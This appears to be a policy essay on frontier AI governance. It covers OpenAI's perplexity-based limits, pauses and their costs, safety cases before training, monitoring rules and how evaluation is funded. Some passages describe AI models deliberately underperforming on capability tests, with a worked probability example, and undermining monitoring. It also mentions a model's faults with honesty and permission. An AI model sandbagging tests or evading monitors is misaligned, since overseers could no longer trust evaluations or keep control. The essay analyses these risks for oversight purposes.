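Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that all developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he expects that AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that capability might then grow faster than monitoring improves.

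His main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50% for the correct token.

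Unlike a benchmark, perplexity needs no expert-written questions, and it still registers small improvements after a model has saturated many tests. But Pachocki concedes that it does not translate directly into task performance, that developers use different data, and that chain-of-thought reasoning adds capability without lowering perplexity. OpenAI's figures also come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that low perplexity does not show that a model is safe to use. A perplexity limit would probably have missed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which concerned honesty and permission.

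On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to a series of limits. Developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This condition is more relevant than perplexity, but it also requires a trustworthy test of the monitoring.

### The case against slowing down

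Any slowdown faces political opposition in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A government that expects its rivals to continue can reasonably fear that slowing down alone would reduce its influence over the technology without making the world safer.

Rivalry can also obstruct evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By mid-October, AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but its access remains voluntary. An international slowdown would need outside checks on compliance, so disputes like this one make it harder to achieve.

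Companies face a similar problem. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer that stopped alone for two months would fall behind by a factor of about 1.4. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's proposal. thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November.

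The remaining objection is that delay postpones benefits. Existing models stay in use during a training pause, but people who would have gained from better ones have to wait. If b is the benefit lost each month, t the length of the pause in months, H the harm it might prevent and Δp the reduction in the probability of that harm, the pause is worthwhile when

Δp × H > b × t

If the harm is 1,000 times as large as a month's lost benefits, a two-month pause must reduce the probability of harm by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Supporters and opponents could accept the formula and still disagree about Δp, the reduction in probability, which existing evaluations can hardly measure. This is a good reason to set a goal before a pause begins, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the pause improved safety.

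### Safety cases

A safety case, as Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it, is a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A developer could build one for an AI model as follows:

1. Describe the model, its users and the tools it can operate.
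2. State the main claim, for example that releasing the model will not make a serious cyberattack appreciably more likely, and define "serious" and "appreciably".
3. Divide the claim into smaller ones that together would establish it.
4. Attach evidence to each smaller claim, such as test results or records of attacks on the safeguards.
5. List the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims.
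6. Have reviewers look for weaknesses and accept or reject the case.
7. Stop and revise the case if new evidence undermines it.

Requiring safety cases mainly changes what happens when evidence is missing. Under voluntary testing, a developer with no test for a danger can usually go ahead. If it needs an acceptable safety case, the missing test can stop it. The developer then bears more of the consequences of the evaluation gap, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests, but also a reason to write a persuasive case instead of a sound one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe", so whoever decides what is acceptable has much of the power.

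OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This moves the decision to well before release, which makes sense because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI cannot easily match aviation's rigour, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

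According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish the findings of its investigation.

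OpenAI's monitoring rules apply the same burden of proof to individual alerts. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The individual veto is a strength because a majority cannot overrule one worried reviewer. But all the named reviewers hold senior posts at the company whose progress they would be stopping. OpenAI would also let its internal oversight bodies see the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. thezvi doubts that the scheme would be enough, but thinks it would be a vast improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

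### When the case depends on a doubtful test

In 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, the part of a safety case meant to show that a model lacks offensive cyber skills. The evidence would typically be that the model failed a set of hacking tasks.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain dangerous skill. A model without the skill always fails the test, and a model that has it and tries fails 5% of the time. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the skill drops to

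0.05/(0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a model with the skill would underperform on purpose. Its chance of failing the test rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%. The same failed test now leaves a probability of

0.335/(0.335 + 1) ≈ 25%

A reviewer who would accept a 5% risk might well reject a 25% risk, yet the same test result can lead to either estimate, depending only on whether the reviewer assumes the model tried.

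Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it can underperform strategically or undermine monitoring. The developers could retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or argue that their safeguards would contain the model even if it had those abilities. That argument depends on tests of the safeguards, and a model playing the attacker in those tests could also hold back. A safety case therefore cannot repair a bad evaluation, but it can show a reviewer which evaluation the decision depends on and how the conclusion changes if that evaluation is wrong.

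### Costs, adoption and signs of success

| Proposal | Senses addressed | Who pays | Adopted by December 2026 | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step roadmap | Prediction, coverage, independence | Not stated | Parts, in existing programmes | Several countries accept one test result, and use confirms it |
| Continuous outside evaluation | Pace, independence | Governments and philanthropists | Parts, by METR, Epoch AI and others | Some independent test always separates the best models |
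| Public US tests | Coverage, independence, public capacity | Congress | Voluntary testing and a classified cyber benchmark | Outsiders reproduce the published results |
| AISI's guidance and tools | Pace, public capacity | UK taxpayers | Guidance and software published | Other governments run sound tests at lower cost |
| AI-run tests | Pace, coverage | Developers and evaluators | In use at OpenAI | AI judges find planted faults that they do not share |
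| Pauses and common limits | Pace | Developers, and users who wait | Pauses by single companies, no common limit | Safeguards pass a test chosen before the pause |
| Safety cases before training | Prediction, coverage | Developers | Introduced at OpenAI, by its own account | Weak evidence stops a run |

Public evaluation costs little by the industry's standards, but governments fund it very unevenly. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its US counterpart at $10 million. Developers' costs are harder to compare. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors.

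Industry could pay for outside testing too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by frontier developers, that would test models companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this places the measurement inside the institutions being measured. A compulsory levy paid to a public body would answer much of that objection, because developers would provide the money without choosing the tests or deciding which models to submit. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body of their own by early 2027.

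Developers could abandon most of these measures at any time. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The British government plans a narrower duty and intends to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Such a law could preserve evidence from failures even if a company stopped publishing it. A government that required a safety case before training would also need people who could recognise a bad one.
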